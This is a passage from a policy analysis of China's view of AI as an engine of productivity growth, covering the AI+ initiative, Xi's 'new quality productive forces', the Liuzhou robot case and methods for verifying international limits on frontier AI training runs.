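# China's official view of AI as an engine of economic growth, and what it implies for verifying AI limits

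## How Chinese AI policy is announced, and what verifying AI training means

China's leaders describe artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a means of raising productivity across the economy. Their plans and speeches treat it as a general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, meaning that it keeps improving, most sectors can use it, and its users invent further things with it. Above all, they ask officials to promote diffusion, the spread of AI into use by firms, households and public bodies. They write much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and they seldom present the field as a race to build it.

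This emphasis could matter for arms control. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of the most powerful AI models, each would want proof that the other was complying. A government that cares mostly about applications might accept less proof than one that fears losing a race to AGI. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on how much anyone can learn from a Chinese policy document, and partly on what the proof would physically consist of.

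### Who speaks for China on AI

China has parallel Communist Party and state hierarchies, and the Party outranks the state. Matt Sheehan charts the bodies that deal with AI in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and places the real political power with the Party, which directs state bodies through its own commissions or through Party committees inside those bodies.

A policy text has the most authority when it comes from the Party's Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials, or from the Politburo, the two dozen or so people who lead it. The Politburo has a seven-member Standing Committee. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, chairs its roughly weekly meetings and sets their agendas, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. State media seldom report those meetings, so *China watching in the 'New Era'* (Parton 2022), a guide written mainly for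 foreign officials, treats the ones they do report as especially important. The Central Committee usually holds seven full meetings, called plenums, in each five-year term, and issues "decisions" and communiqués from them.

The State Council is China's cabinet and highest administrative body (Ahrens, 2013). It issued both of the big national AI programmes, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI+ initiative of 2025, which is meant to spread AI through industry, science, consumption, public services and government. It issued the AI+ initiative as "Opinions", which carry more weight than the English word suggests. In *Pekingology*, a set of university lecture slides, Lasar (2025) puts laws at the top of the formal ranking, followed by State Council regulations and then ministry rules. Opinions, notices and decisions are outside that ranking and are not formally law, but officials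 treat them as if they were. The State Council addressed the AI+ Opinions to every provincial government and every ministry, according to CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University.

A "plan" or "outline" is looser than an opinion or notice, because it sets goals and guiding ideas rather than norms. The 2017 plan dates from what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, which lasted until early 2020 and combined heavy investment with minimal regulation. CSET found many ambitious undertakings in the plan but no indication of who would carry them out. In practice, the Ministry of Science and Technology led the work, and Sheehan thinks it probably also wrote the plan.

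Five-year plans have a higher standing than either programme. The Central Committee issues a proposal, the State Council develops it into a full plan, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, adopts the plan. Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, an unofficial translation of the latest proposal, includes a call to implement AI+ comprehensively. The Central Committee thus endorsed a State Council programme.

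The ministries turn all this into rules and action plans. Sheehan notes that almost all of China's AI regulations come from this level, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, has written most of the binding ones. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial uses. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, leads the implementation of AI+. The science ministry led implementation of the 2017 plan, and the change of agency is a modest sign that the leadership now treats AI as a matter of economic management as much as research.

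The Foreign Ministry writes its AI policy texts for a foreign audience. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), an advocacy memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, lists the ministry's two main AI texts as the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025. These are diplomatic proposals that impose no requirements on Chinese companies, but they are the best guide to what Beijing would like other states to agree to. The ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates its AI work, and Sheehan expects that department to run the Chinese side of AI talks with Washington if the ministry gets the lead.

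State media carry the least weight, and some outlets carry much less than others. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites a ranking by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Swaine that sorts sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. Major commentaries in the *People's Daily*, the Party's flagship newspaper, are worth reading even when the byline is fictitious. Foreign reporters often quote the *Global Times*, which is also state-run, but it is a poor guide to what the leadership thinks.

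### What a readout can show

Much of the evidence about the leadership's view of AI comes from readouts, the official summaries of closed meetings. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) reproduces one in full. On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI, at which Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, lectured and Xi spoke. The readout, by the state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on Gao's lecture and one on the members' discussion, and nearly everything else is Xi's instructions. It doesn't say who asked what, or whether anyone disagreed.

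That is to be expected given the purpose of these sessions. DigiChina cites the scholar Yiyi Lu's observation that they also send signals to lower officials, build consensus among leaders, advance policies and polish the leaders' image. So a readout is good evidence of what the leaders want others to hear and act on. Officials and researchers do act on these signals, and Lasar describes scientists flooding their fields with papers on whatever topics the state favours. Even if the leaders praised AI applications only as a bluff, their praise would still lead people to build many of them.

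An official text is much weaker evidence of what leaders believe. Parton warns that rhetoric can differ from reality, and gives the example of a property tax that the authorities had announced several times in a decade without visible progress. A text that doesn't mention AGI is even harder to interpret, because a leader who thinks AGI is decades away could approve it, and so could one who thinks AGI is close but doesn't want to alarm Washington. Parton accepts that a missing word or person can be significant, but he recalls observers who made too much of one senior leader's two-week absence from meetings. He advises comparing each text with earlier ones from similar occasions, and the Chinese version with the English. In 2018 the official English coverage of the AI session had considerably less detail than the Chinese.

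Miller argues that patient, close reading of official media can still be informative, but readers do not always agree on what the documents mean. Johnson (2025) reads the same series of documents and finds AGI in them from the start, first as a long-term research prospect in the 2017 plan and by 2025 as an explicit goal.

The main documents and statements since 2017 are these:

- July 2017: the State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan.
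- 31 October 2018: the Politburo holds a study session on AI.
- 20 October 2023: the Foreign Ministry publishes the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- 25 April 2025: the Politburo holds another study session on AI.
- 26 July 2025: the Foreign Ministry publishes the Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- 26 August 2025: the State Council releases the AI+ Opinions, dated 21 August.
- October 2025: the Central Committee adopts its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, covering 2026 to 2030.
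- 17 July 2026: Xi speaks on AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- 9 October 2026: Xinhua, in China Daily's *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026), reports joint guidelines from the Central Committee and the State Council on "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth through innovation and higher productivity.

### What a limit on frontier training would restrict

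To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. Training the most capable models of the day, known as frontier training, takes a great deal of compute. "Compute" refers both to the chips and data centres used and to the amount of calculation they perform. The simplest limit would be a ceiling on the total calculation in one training run.

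Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use such a ceiling as one of their worked cases. They regard the size of a run as a rough measure of danger that will become less reliable over time, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute and because a model can also become dangerous through later training or the way people use it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus on "large-scale" activity, which they define as using thousands of high-end chips over several months.

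A ceiling of this kind would allow most everyday uses of AI. Running an existing model, as a factory or hospital might, is called inference and would not break a rule on training. These users would lose only the better models that developers might otherwise have built.

### How one government could check another

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Baker and colleagues divide it into four parts. The checking party has to establish that the other's declared computing jobs happened as described, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that no undeclared jobs ran in known data centres, and that no hidden data centres exist. A party that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so if the chance of detection is 90 per cent for three parts and 30 per cent for the fourth, the system's chance of catching it is roughly 30 per cent.

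Chips are the obvious place to start. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart, so tracking new chips from the factory is comparatively easy. A government would declare how many chips it has and where they are, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample against that declaration. The millions of chips already in use are harder to track because, as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has kept a central record of them.

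Satellites can detect the construction of data centres, chip plants and power lines, but not what computations run inside a building. They are also unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. A state could disguise the building, put it underground, or spread one training run over many small sites. On-site inspectors can learn more by counting chips, installing cameras and monitoring what goes in and out, and nuclear arms treaties offer a precedent for such inspections. But even an accurate chip count does not show what the chips have been used for.

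The operator would keep a log of computing jobs. Inspectors would pick some of them, re-run parts in a data centre that both governments trust, and check whether the results match. For example, a site with 10,000 chips running for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If the operator can account for 95 per cent of them, about 1.1 million remain unexplained, equal to 500 chips running for the whole period. The inspectors must decide whether that is enough for a forbidden training run, alone or combined with unexplained hours from other sites.

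Re-running a job exposes code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They therefore like a cruder method, in which engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still send text answers to users, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run efficiently. Cameras and inspections could confirm the wiring without anyone looking at the code. More ambitious schemes would attach sealed monitoring devices to the chips or build monitoring into the chips themselves.

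Finally, inspectors could interview staff, and a treaty could protect and reward whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and a secret project of that size would need a lot of people to keep quiet. A determined state would respond with a small, carefully vetted team, and automating the engineering work would make such a team easier to assemble.

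The two surveys judged the readiness of these methods as follows:

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts | Feasible within a year | A way to declare chips; someone must still check the declarations |
| Satellite images | Feasible within a year, with poor discrimination | Supplement only |
| On-site inspections | Feasible within a year, given political consent | Supplement only, when the aim is to find hidden sites |
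| Re-running logged jobs | Needs a mutually trusted data centre; work must start early | Needs trusted clusters and better tests for faked records |
| Monitors attached to chips | One to two years to develop, about another to install | Unsolved technical problems; open to evasion until research advances |
| Security features inside chips | At least two years, perhaps three to five | Severe security problems; existing chips may need replacing |
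| Interviews and whistleblowers | Feasible within a year | Closest to ready, with unclear reliability |

They largely agree that the hardware needs years of work, but they differ more over inspections. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and rely on physical access to make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues ask whether a method could work on its own against a state determined to cheat, and inspections to find hidden data centres fail that test.

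On either view, a government that wanted serious proof soon would have to rely on spying, or on sending its people into the other side's data centres and questioning the other side's engineers. It would almost certainly have to accept the same at home, so a government deciding how much proof to ask for must also decide how much it is willing to reveal. If Beijing values AI mainly as an engine of growth, would it demand less proof that its rivals are keeping to limits on frontier training? Does its conduct in arms control and in its AI talks with the United States support this?

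## AI as a "new quality productive force"

Much of the argument that Beijing values AI chiefly for growth relies on the phrase "new quality productive forces". The phrase sounds odd in English because it combines a concept from Karl Marx with a statistic from modern growth economics. The Marxist concept helps explain why technology policy has become Party doctrine, and the statistic helps explain why the Party is so keen to spread AI through the economy.

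### The Marxist background

In Marxist theory, the productive forces are the workers, tools and materials a society uses in production. The relations of production are the social arrangements for producing, such as who owns the tools and who works for whom. Marx argued in the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* that productive forces develop within a set of property relations until the two come into conflict. The relations then become "fetters" on further development, and an era of social revolution begins.

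Sayer (1987), in *The Violence of Abstraction*, points out that Marx doesn't define productive forces in the preface, and that he either leaves most of the other key terms undefined or defines them circularly. This gives later Marxists a lot of room to interpret them.

Developing productive forces is central to how China's Communist Party describes itself. Qiushi's *Understanding New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerating Their Development* (2024), a commentary in the Party's main theoretical journal, quotes Mao Zedong on liberating the productive forces and Deng Xiaoping on developing them as socialism's fundamental task. It also describes socialism's strength as its ability to develop them faster and better than capitalism can. On that view, weak productivity growth is both an economic problem and evidence against the political system.

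### Xi's definition

Xi first used the phrase in September 2023, on a tour of the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, according to Xinhua's *Xictionary* (2024). It spread quickly, and Trivium China's *Xi's big idea* (2024) called it something of a buzzword that nobody had explained much.

Xi explained new quality productive forces at a Politburo study session on 31 January 2024. The official English text, *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority* (Xi, 2024), defines them as an advanced form of productivity that is led by innovation and has left the traditional pattern of growth behind. They combine high technology, high performance and high quality. They come from revolutionary breakthroughs in technology, new ways of allocating the factors of production (labour, capital, data and so on) and the deep upgrading of industry. They involve better workers, tools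 and materials, better combinations of the three, and a significant rise in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.

AI fits this scheme easily. A model is a tool, and the Qiushi commentary already counts data among the things that people work on.

Xi has returned to the subject at each annual session of the legislature. In March 2024 he told delegates from Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province, that developing new quality productive forces did not mean abandoning traditional industries, and he warned against rushing in all at once, creating bubbles and applying a single model to every region. In 2025 he called scientific and industrial innovation the basic path to developing these forces. *New Guidance from General Secretary Xi on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (Yan and Li, 2026), published by Xinhua, reports that in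 March 2026 he asked for breakthroughs in original research and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. He also told officials not to look at GDP growth alone.

### Why it matters that this is doctrine

Xi said that he had coined the term because productive forces are "the final cause of all social and political changes". That justification makes it hard for officials to treat the policy as one priority among many. Six days after the Jiangsu remarks, a summary of them appeared in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Reference Materials for Staff Theoretical Study* (2024), which the university's Party committee compiles for staff to study.

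The doctrine that the relations of production must suit the productive forces also makes university pay, bank lending, data ownership and market regulation part of technology policy. Xi applies the theory much less radically than Marx did. He treats the fetters on the productive forces as bottlenecks in markets and research institutions, for the Party to remove through reform rather than revolution.

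The term overlaps with several others, including "high-quality development", which means growth that is more efficient, greener and less dependent on sheer expansion. New quality productive forces are the means of reaching that goal.

People more often confuse new quality productive forces with emerging industries. In Beijing News's *NDRC Official Answers Questions on the Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026), an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) complains that some people had taken the term to mean only new industries, and that different regions had then picked the same ones. The official distinguishes the quality of production from the industry it appears in. By this reasoning, a steelworks that uses AI to waste less ore can count, while the fifth robot factory in a province might only duplicate existing investment.

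The doctrine differs less from ordinary industrial policy, which usually means picking sectors and giving them money or protection. Beijing does plenty of that under the new label. The doctrine adds institutional reform and a test that applies to the whole economy. A favoured sector could double its output and still fail that test if it used too much capital and labour to do so.

### The October 2026 guidelines

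China Daily's *Top-level policies to boost new quality productive forces* (2026) describes the joint guidelines of 9 October 2026 as the first systematic policy document on the concept. The Chinese text of the guidelines, the Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026), has 19 measures in five areas, and AI appears in three of them.

| Area | Measures | Content on AI |
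|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 5 | AI to change how scientists work and make research more efficient |
| Linking science to industry | 5 | Full implementation of the AI+ initiative; a national computing network; AI in robots and other physical machines as a future industry |
| Ways of developing, mostly green | 3 | None |
| Institutions and markets | 4 | Stronger governance of AI; more automated supervision by regulators |
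| Talent | 2 | None |

The main passage on AI is the tenth measure. It directs officials to upgrade traditional industries with AI, to speed its use in connected cars, phones, computers and humanoid robots, and to set up national bases for piloting industrial applications. It also calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, more computing power and data, and a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. The guidelines do not mention AGI.

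AI's place in the scheme has shifted slightly. The State Council's June 2025 progress report to the legislature, translated by NPC Observer as *Report on the Development of New Quality Productive Forces* (2025), puts AI first in a list of "future industries" that also includes biomanufacturing and quantum technology. The 2026 guidelines keep only AI for robots and other machines on that list, and a separate measure covers AI in general as something for every industry to use.

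The leadership also wants research to follow demand more closely. Earlier reforms concentrated on moving laboratory results into industry. In People's Daily's *Developing New Quality Productive Forces According to Local Conditions* (2026), the NDRC official points to a new instruction to assign research tasks according to the needs of major national engineering projects. Evaluators will judge finished research projects partly by whether anyone has used the results.

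The guidelines name a substantial rise in total factor productivity as the core test of success. Tao and Ma (2026), in *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces*, translate this for the Global Times as the "core indicator", but the Chinese word is closer to the less precise "hallmark", and the guidelines set no figure. The leadership does, however, threaten to hold officials responsible for large losses from blind investment, and it forbids them to misuse policies in the name of new quality productive forces.

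### What total factor productivity measures

Economists usually split growth into its sources with this equation:

gY = gA + αgK + (1 − α)gL

Here gY is the growth of output, gK the growth of capital (machines, buildings, roads, data centres) and gL the growth of labour. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. Economists do not directly observe gA, the growth of total factor productivity, so they calculate it as the part of output growth that capital and labour do not account for.

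Take an illustrative economy, with round numbers that are not estimates for China. Output grows by 4.8 per cent a year, capital by 6 per cent and labour by −0.5 per cent, because the workforce is ageing and shrinking. Let α be 0.5. Then:

4.8 = gA + (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × −0.5) = gA + 3 − 0.25

So gA is 2.05 per cent. Capital contributes 3 of the 4.8 points, and the shrinking workforce takes a quarter of a point away.

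In this economy, capital grows faster than output, so after ten years each unit of capital produces about 11 per cent less. At some point investors and local governments will stop building at that rate. If capital then grows only as fast as output, the equation becomes gY = 2.05 + 0.5gY − 0.25, and growth falls from 4.8 to 3.6 per cent. To get back to 4.8 per cent without another investment boom, productivity would have to grow by 2.65 per cent a year instead of 2.05.

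A government in this position would hope to get that extra 0.6 points of productivity growth from AI. It can't quickly increase its working-age population, and more construction adds less and less to growth. The extra productivity growth would eventually add 1.2 points to total growth, because higher output also funds more capital.

China's situation resembles the example in direction, though not in the exact numbers. The government's 2026 growth target is 4.5 to 5 per cent, and the China Daily article refers to diminishing returns from property and infrastructure. *Structure Changes, Efficiency Changes and Development of New Quality Productive Forces* measures China's total factor productivity and compares it with other countries'. According to its abstract, few researchers had studied the new concept this way, even though Xi had made productivity its central test.

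gA is a residual, so it picks up everything the equation leaves out, including better management, the movement of workers from farms to factories, and errors in the data. A rise in gA would therefore not prove that AI had caused it.

But the Party's core test, total factor productivity, does favour using AI over building it. A new data centre counts as capital, so building one raises capital growth (gK). Total factor productivity rises only if people then produce more than the added capital and labour account for. A country could train excellent models and still see little gain in total factor productivity if it left its factories and hospitals as they were.

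### General-purpose technologies and the rise of great powers

The economic theory closest to this outlook concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Makers and users of these technologies give each other reasons to innovate. Better electric motors encouraged the design of new machine tools, and demand for those tools encouraged further improvements in motors. Progress can also stall if factory owners wait for better technology while its makers wait for customers, which is one argument for governments to help early users.

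The gains from a new technology usually come late. When they first bought electric motors, many factory owners just replaced the steam engine and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor, which required new buildings, new skills and much trial and error.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has turned this history into a theory of international power. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, Ding (2021) proposes that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely across its economy pulls ahead, and that sustained productivity growth then pays for military and diplomatic power. The conventional view is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries and collecting the monopoly profits. The Foundation for American Innovation's review, *From Laboratory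 to Hegemony*, likens the process Ding describes to a marathon, which a patient and adaptable country can win without leading at the start.

Japan is the most useful precedent. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's later book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes how American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Ding argues that Japan failed to do so because the United States was better at getting computers into use across the rest of its economy.

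If Ding is right about AI, a government could sensibly let a rival train the best model first, as long as its own firms could soon get something nearly as good and use it more widely. A rival's secret training run would still be unwelcome, but it probably wouldn't decide the contest.

### Objections to the diffusion argument

There have only been a few industrial revolutions, and each had many causes. Ding accepts a version of this point. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he says that his book doesn't fully explain why Britain became a great power, only how technology drove its rise, if it did. That limit is reasonable, but it makes the theory a weaker guide to what will happen next.

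Diffusion also depends on access, because a country can adopt a foreign invention only if the inventor sells it, publishes it or fails to keep it secret. The State Council admits in its 2025 report that China depends heavily on others for core technologies in integrated circuits and industrial machine tools. If foreign governments withhold the best chips, Chinese firms will have less computing power to run models as well as to train them. So a government that cared only about diffusion would still have reasons to want its own frontier industry.

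The most important objection for arms control is that AI might break the historical pattern by automating research. Unlike electricity, an AI system that can do research could help build its own successor, which could then do the research even faster.

How much a latecomer is hurt by delay depends on how fast the technology improves. If it gets 5 per cent better each year, a country three years behind has tools about 14 per cent worse than the leader's, and could plausibly make up for that by using them in more places. If the technology doubles in capability every year, the same country's tools are only one-eighth as good, and even enthusiastic provincial officials are unlikely to close that gap.

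Defenders of the diffusion view can reply that a model eight times better at some measured task won't make a steelworks eight times more productive, because furnaces, permits, experiments and customers still take time. Ideas also spread, and followers can often copy a method with far fewer resources than the leader needed to find it. These replies are strong for steelworks but much weaker for cyberattack, weapons design or AI research itself, where a small group could use a large lead without waiting for the rest of the economy. How much the old pattern still applies therefore depends on how completely AI can automate research, which we can't learn from the history of electricity.

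### Whether Chinese texts use this reasoning

Chinese official sources use part of the theory of general-purpose technologies. The Qiushi commentary recounts three industrial revolutions, driven by mechanisation, electrification and information technology, and notes that some countries became world powers "in one leap" by seizing the opportunity. Closer to the theory is the argument of the NDRC official, who justifies the emphasis on AI+ by pointing to China's complete range of industries, huge market and many possible uses for AI. These should create a cycle in which innovation leads to applications, which spur further innovation. Economists describe much the same feedback between inventors and users.

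Officials also recognise that diffusion is a Chinese weakness. They often complain that science and the economy are "two separate skins", meaning that researchers produce papers and patents that industry never uses. Much of the reform programme in the guidelines is meant to fix this.

The Chinese texts do not include Ding's claim that being first matters less than people think. The Qiushi commentary calls on China to "take the lead" in developing productive forces amid fierce international competition. The first measure in the October 2026 guidelines concerns original and disruptive research, and the second concerns breakthroughs in core technologies. The legislature's current five-year plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development*, mentions new quality productive forces in the title of its part on scientific self-reliance.

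The guidelines hint at the automated-research argument only once, in a sentence on using AI to transform how scientists work. Its stated purpose is to make research more efficient. The sentence comes at the end of the measure on turning research into practical production, after the provisions for pilot plants and for licensing university inventions to small firms.

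## The AI+ initiative: targets, instruments and results

The State Council's AI+ Opinions of August 2025 turn the general aim of raising productivity with AI into a programme with dates. In CSET's translation they are ten pages long, and most of the text is about where officials should promote AI. It lists six fields:

| Field | What the Opinions ask for |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Faster discovery, large scientific models, open datasets |
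| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and services; smarter farm machinery and plant breeding |
| Consumption | AI assistants and companions; connected cars, phones, home devices and wearables |
| People's livelihoods | AI at work, in schools, in medicine and in the care of children and the elderly |
| Governance | AI in city planning, official paperwork, public tenders, disaster response and public security |
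| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations |

The Opinions put science ahead of industry. They call for AI to speed up both major discoveries and the work of turning them into products.

The rest of the text describes eight kinds of support: better models, data, computing power, conditions for developing applications, open-source software, skilled people, funding and law, and security. The NDRC coordinates the effort, which the Opinions present as a way to "incubate" new quality productive forces.

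### The 70 and 90 per cent targets

The AI+ initiative's targets for 2027 are to integrate AI broadly and deeply with all six fields and to raise the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" above 70 per cent. By 2030 that rate should exceed 90 per cent, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. The 2035 goal, which has no numerical target, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society.

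The first target of 70 per cent applies to "new generation" terminal devices and intelligent agents, rather than to AI adoption in general. A terminal device is a machine that people use directly, and the Opinions give cars, phones, computers, robots, home devices and wearables as examples. An intelligent agent is software that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. The Opinions don't explain how to combine devices and software in one figure, what makes a device "new generation", or what the 70 per cent is a share of.

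The choice of unit can decide the result. Imagine a country with 1,000 adults, 900 phones and 100 firms, whose staff complete 10,000 tasks a day:

| What officials count | Result | Above 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| Phones with AI features | 675 of 900, or 75% | Yes |
| Adults who used AI in the past six months | 550 of 1,000, or 55% | No |
| Firms that use AI for at least one purpose | 72 of 100, or 72% | Yes |
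| Tasks that AI does or helps with | 800 of 10,000, or 8% | No |

If manufacturers put AI features in every new phone, the first figure will rise as people replace their old ones, and China could meet the target even if nobody uses the features. The share of tasks would be a much better indicator of productivity, but it is the hardest of the four figures to measure.

The percentages may never have been meant for measurement. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment by Arcesati for the German research institute MERICS, calls them aspirational and cites observers who treat such numbers as signals. On this reading, the central leadership uses them to show officials and companies where to direct their effort. An undefined percentage can serve that purpose, but it can't be used in 2027 to judge whether the policy has worked.

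### What the Opinions say about models and computing clusters

The Opinions say much less about making models more capable than about using them, but they do ask for basic theory, new model architectures, several technical approaches at once and more efficient training. They also ask for tests of model capability, to help developers keep improving their models. A separate paragraph supports AI chips and calls for faster progress on "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology", which connects very large numbers of chips to work together.

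The Opinions never mention AGI. They also set no goal for matching the best foreign models and give no figure for the size of a cluster or training run.

A very large cluster can train a frontier model or run existing models for millions of people, and the Opinions don't specify a use. In September 2026 the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use, reported that China's first homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI chips was in operation. According to *China's Generative AI Users Pass 700 Million* (Wang, 2026), the cluster's chips, storage, networking and cooling all use Chinese technology. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would want to know what a cluster of that size was running, even if its owner had built it to serve factories.

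### How a central target becomes local action

The State Council leaves most of the detail to ministries. Eight of them issued a plan for manufacturing, which CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* describes as unusually detailed for a national AI policy. The National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's plan, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), covers uses such as predicting equipment failures and replacing people in dangerous coal-mining jobs. The industry ministry followed in September 2026 with a plan for software, which Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) summarises.

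| Plan | Deadline | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use; 1,000 industrial agents; 100 datasets; 500 typical applications; 1,000 benchmark firms |
| Energy | 2027 | At least 5 specialised models in deep use; at least 10 demonstration projects; 100 typical applications; 100 technical standards |
| Software | 2028 | Advanced coding tools and platforms in more than 20,000 major software firms; 100 benchmark agent applications; at least 5 open-source projects |

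A "benchmark" firm or application is one that officials hold up for others to copy. These targets are much easier to check than the 70 per cent target, because an official can count datasets and demonstration projects. They are also easier to meet without changing much, since a ministry can select 1,000 benchmark firms by publishing a list. None of these headline targets concerns output per worker.

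Provinces and cities then write their own plans. Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, has a five-year AI plan that favours robots and agents for particular industries, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Local governments also act as investors. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises an April 2026 working paper by Harvard researchers Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, which calls China an "investor-state". China has more than 2,000 state-backed investment funds, called government guidance funds, that put trillions of yuan into sectors such as semiconductors and robots.

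The government can create demand for AI by instructing state-owned firms to use it. Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* reports that the agency supervising the largest of these firms has published about 100 benchmark uses of AI in 20 sectors. The firms have also built more than 100 industry-specific models and assembled more than 1,000 datasets. Public procurement can also create demand for private developers' products. The Opinions call for officials to make full use of it but attach no budget.

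Computing power is more expensive. The Opinions call for making it cheap, easy to use and available through the cloud, and state telecom companies are building clusters and running platforms to distribute it. Arcesati reports that the government also gives data centres incentives to switch from American to Chinese chips, and cites a Bloomberg report of plans for up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies to semiconductor companies. That money serves self-reliance at least as much as diffusion, since a factory owner who wanted the best computing for the price might well choose Nvidia.

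China has more than 30 national pilot bases, which are shared sites where companies can test AI systems before using them widely. In the eastern city of Jinan, for example, Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software, covering product design, production control and business management. The company plans 20 demonstration uses, which other firms could then copy at lower cost.

The Opinions support open-source AI for similar reasons. A factory can download an open model, adapt it and run it without paying for a licence or sending its data to the developer. To get more such models, the Opinions encourage universities to give students course credit, and teachers recognition, for contributing to open-source projects.

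They also ask for more tolerance of failed trials, since officials who expect punishment for every failure will back only safe projects. But under the October 2026 guidelines, officials could be held responsible for large losses from blind investment. Local leaders will have to guess which experiments will count as blind investment.

### Liuzhou and its humanoid robots

Liuzhou, a car-making city in southern China, has used several of these instruments on UBTECH, a Shenzhen-based maker of humanoid robots founded in 2012. UBTECH designed its Walker S series for factories. The city already had a potential customer in Dongfeng Liuzhou Motors, a carmaker that announced plans to put 20 of the earlier Walker S1 robots into its plant. The carmaker described this as the world's first use of a batch of humanoid robots in a car factory.

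The city government invested 200 million yuan (about $29 million) in UBTECH to help it join the local car industry's supply chain, according to the HBS AI Institute. UBTECH also received land grants. Its Liuzhou plant reportedly made its first Walker S2 in June 2025 and its 1,000th that December, although MERICS's *UBTech* puts production for the year at 500.

The city has also invested in the suppliers. Bamboo Works' *Meitu does resources* describes a 660 million yuan fund for companies in the robot supply chain, especially makers of core components. Two Liuzhou government funds contributed 360 million yuan and UBTECH the other 300 million. If the city's stake in UBTECH is separate, the city has committed 560 million yuan in total.

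On 12 September 2026 UBTECH began production at a new factory in Liuzhou. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives the factory's capacity as 10,000 robots a year, and Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives its area as 14,000 square metres. At one robot every ten minutes, one eight-hour shift a day could make 10,000 robots in about 210 working days.

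Selling them will be harder. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). At that rate, UBTECH would use less than a fifth of the new plant's capacity. Its revenue doubled in a year, but it lost 339 million yuan in those six months.

Some buyers also want robots for purposes other than assembly-line work. UBTECH announced in November 2025 that its second-largest order of the year, worth 159 million yuan, was for a data collection centre in Zigong. The robots there presumably produce training data for better robots, which may be a sensible investment but does not yet increase car production.

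UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 robot was at most half as efficient as a human worker. It hopes to reach 80 per cent of human efficiency by 2027. The S2 could be worth having even if it is slow, because it changes its own battery and can work almost without a break. At half a person's speed, it would do 10 hours of human work in 20 hours. Whether that saves money depends on the robot's price, how often it breaks down and how many people have to watch it.

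Liuzhou is already doing well on the measures that ministries like to count. It has a new factory in a favoured industry, and every robot the factory makes is a smart device. But the factory and its robots count as capital in the growth equation, just as a data centre does, so they don't raise total factor productivity by themselves.

The case is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than a speech would be, because a government that praised applications only to seem relaxed about AGI would not need a city to spend hundreds of millions of yuan on a robot maker and its suppliers. But the spending doesn't show that Beijing is neglecting frontier models, since a large state can pay for both.

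### How many people and firms use AI

Officials have published several adoption figures since the summer of 2026, and the figures differ for the same reason that the imaginary country could pass or fail.

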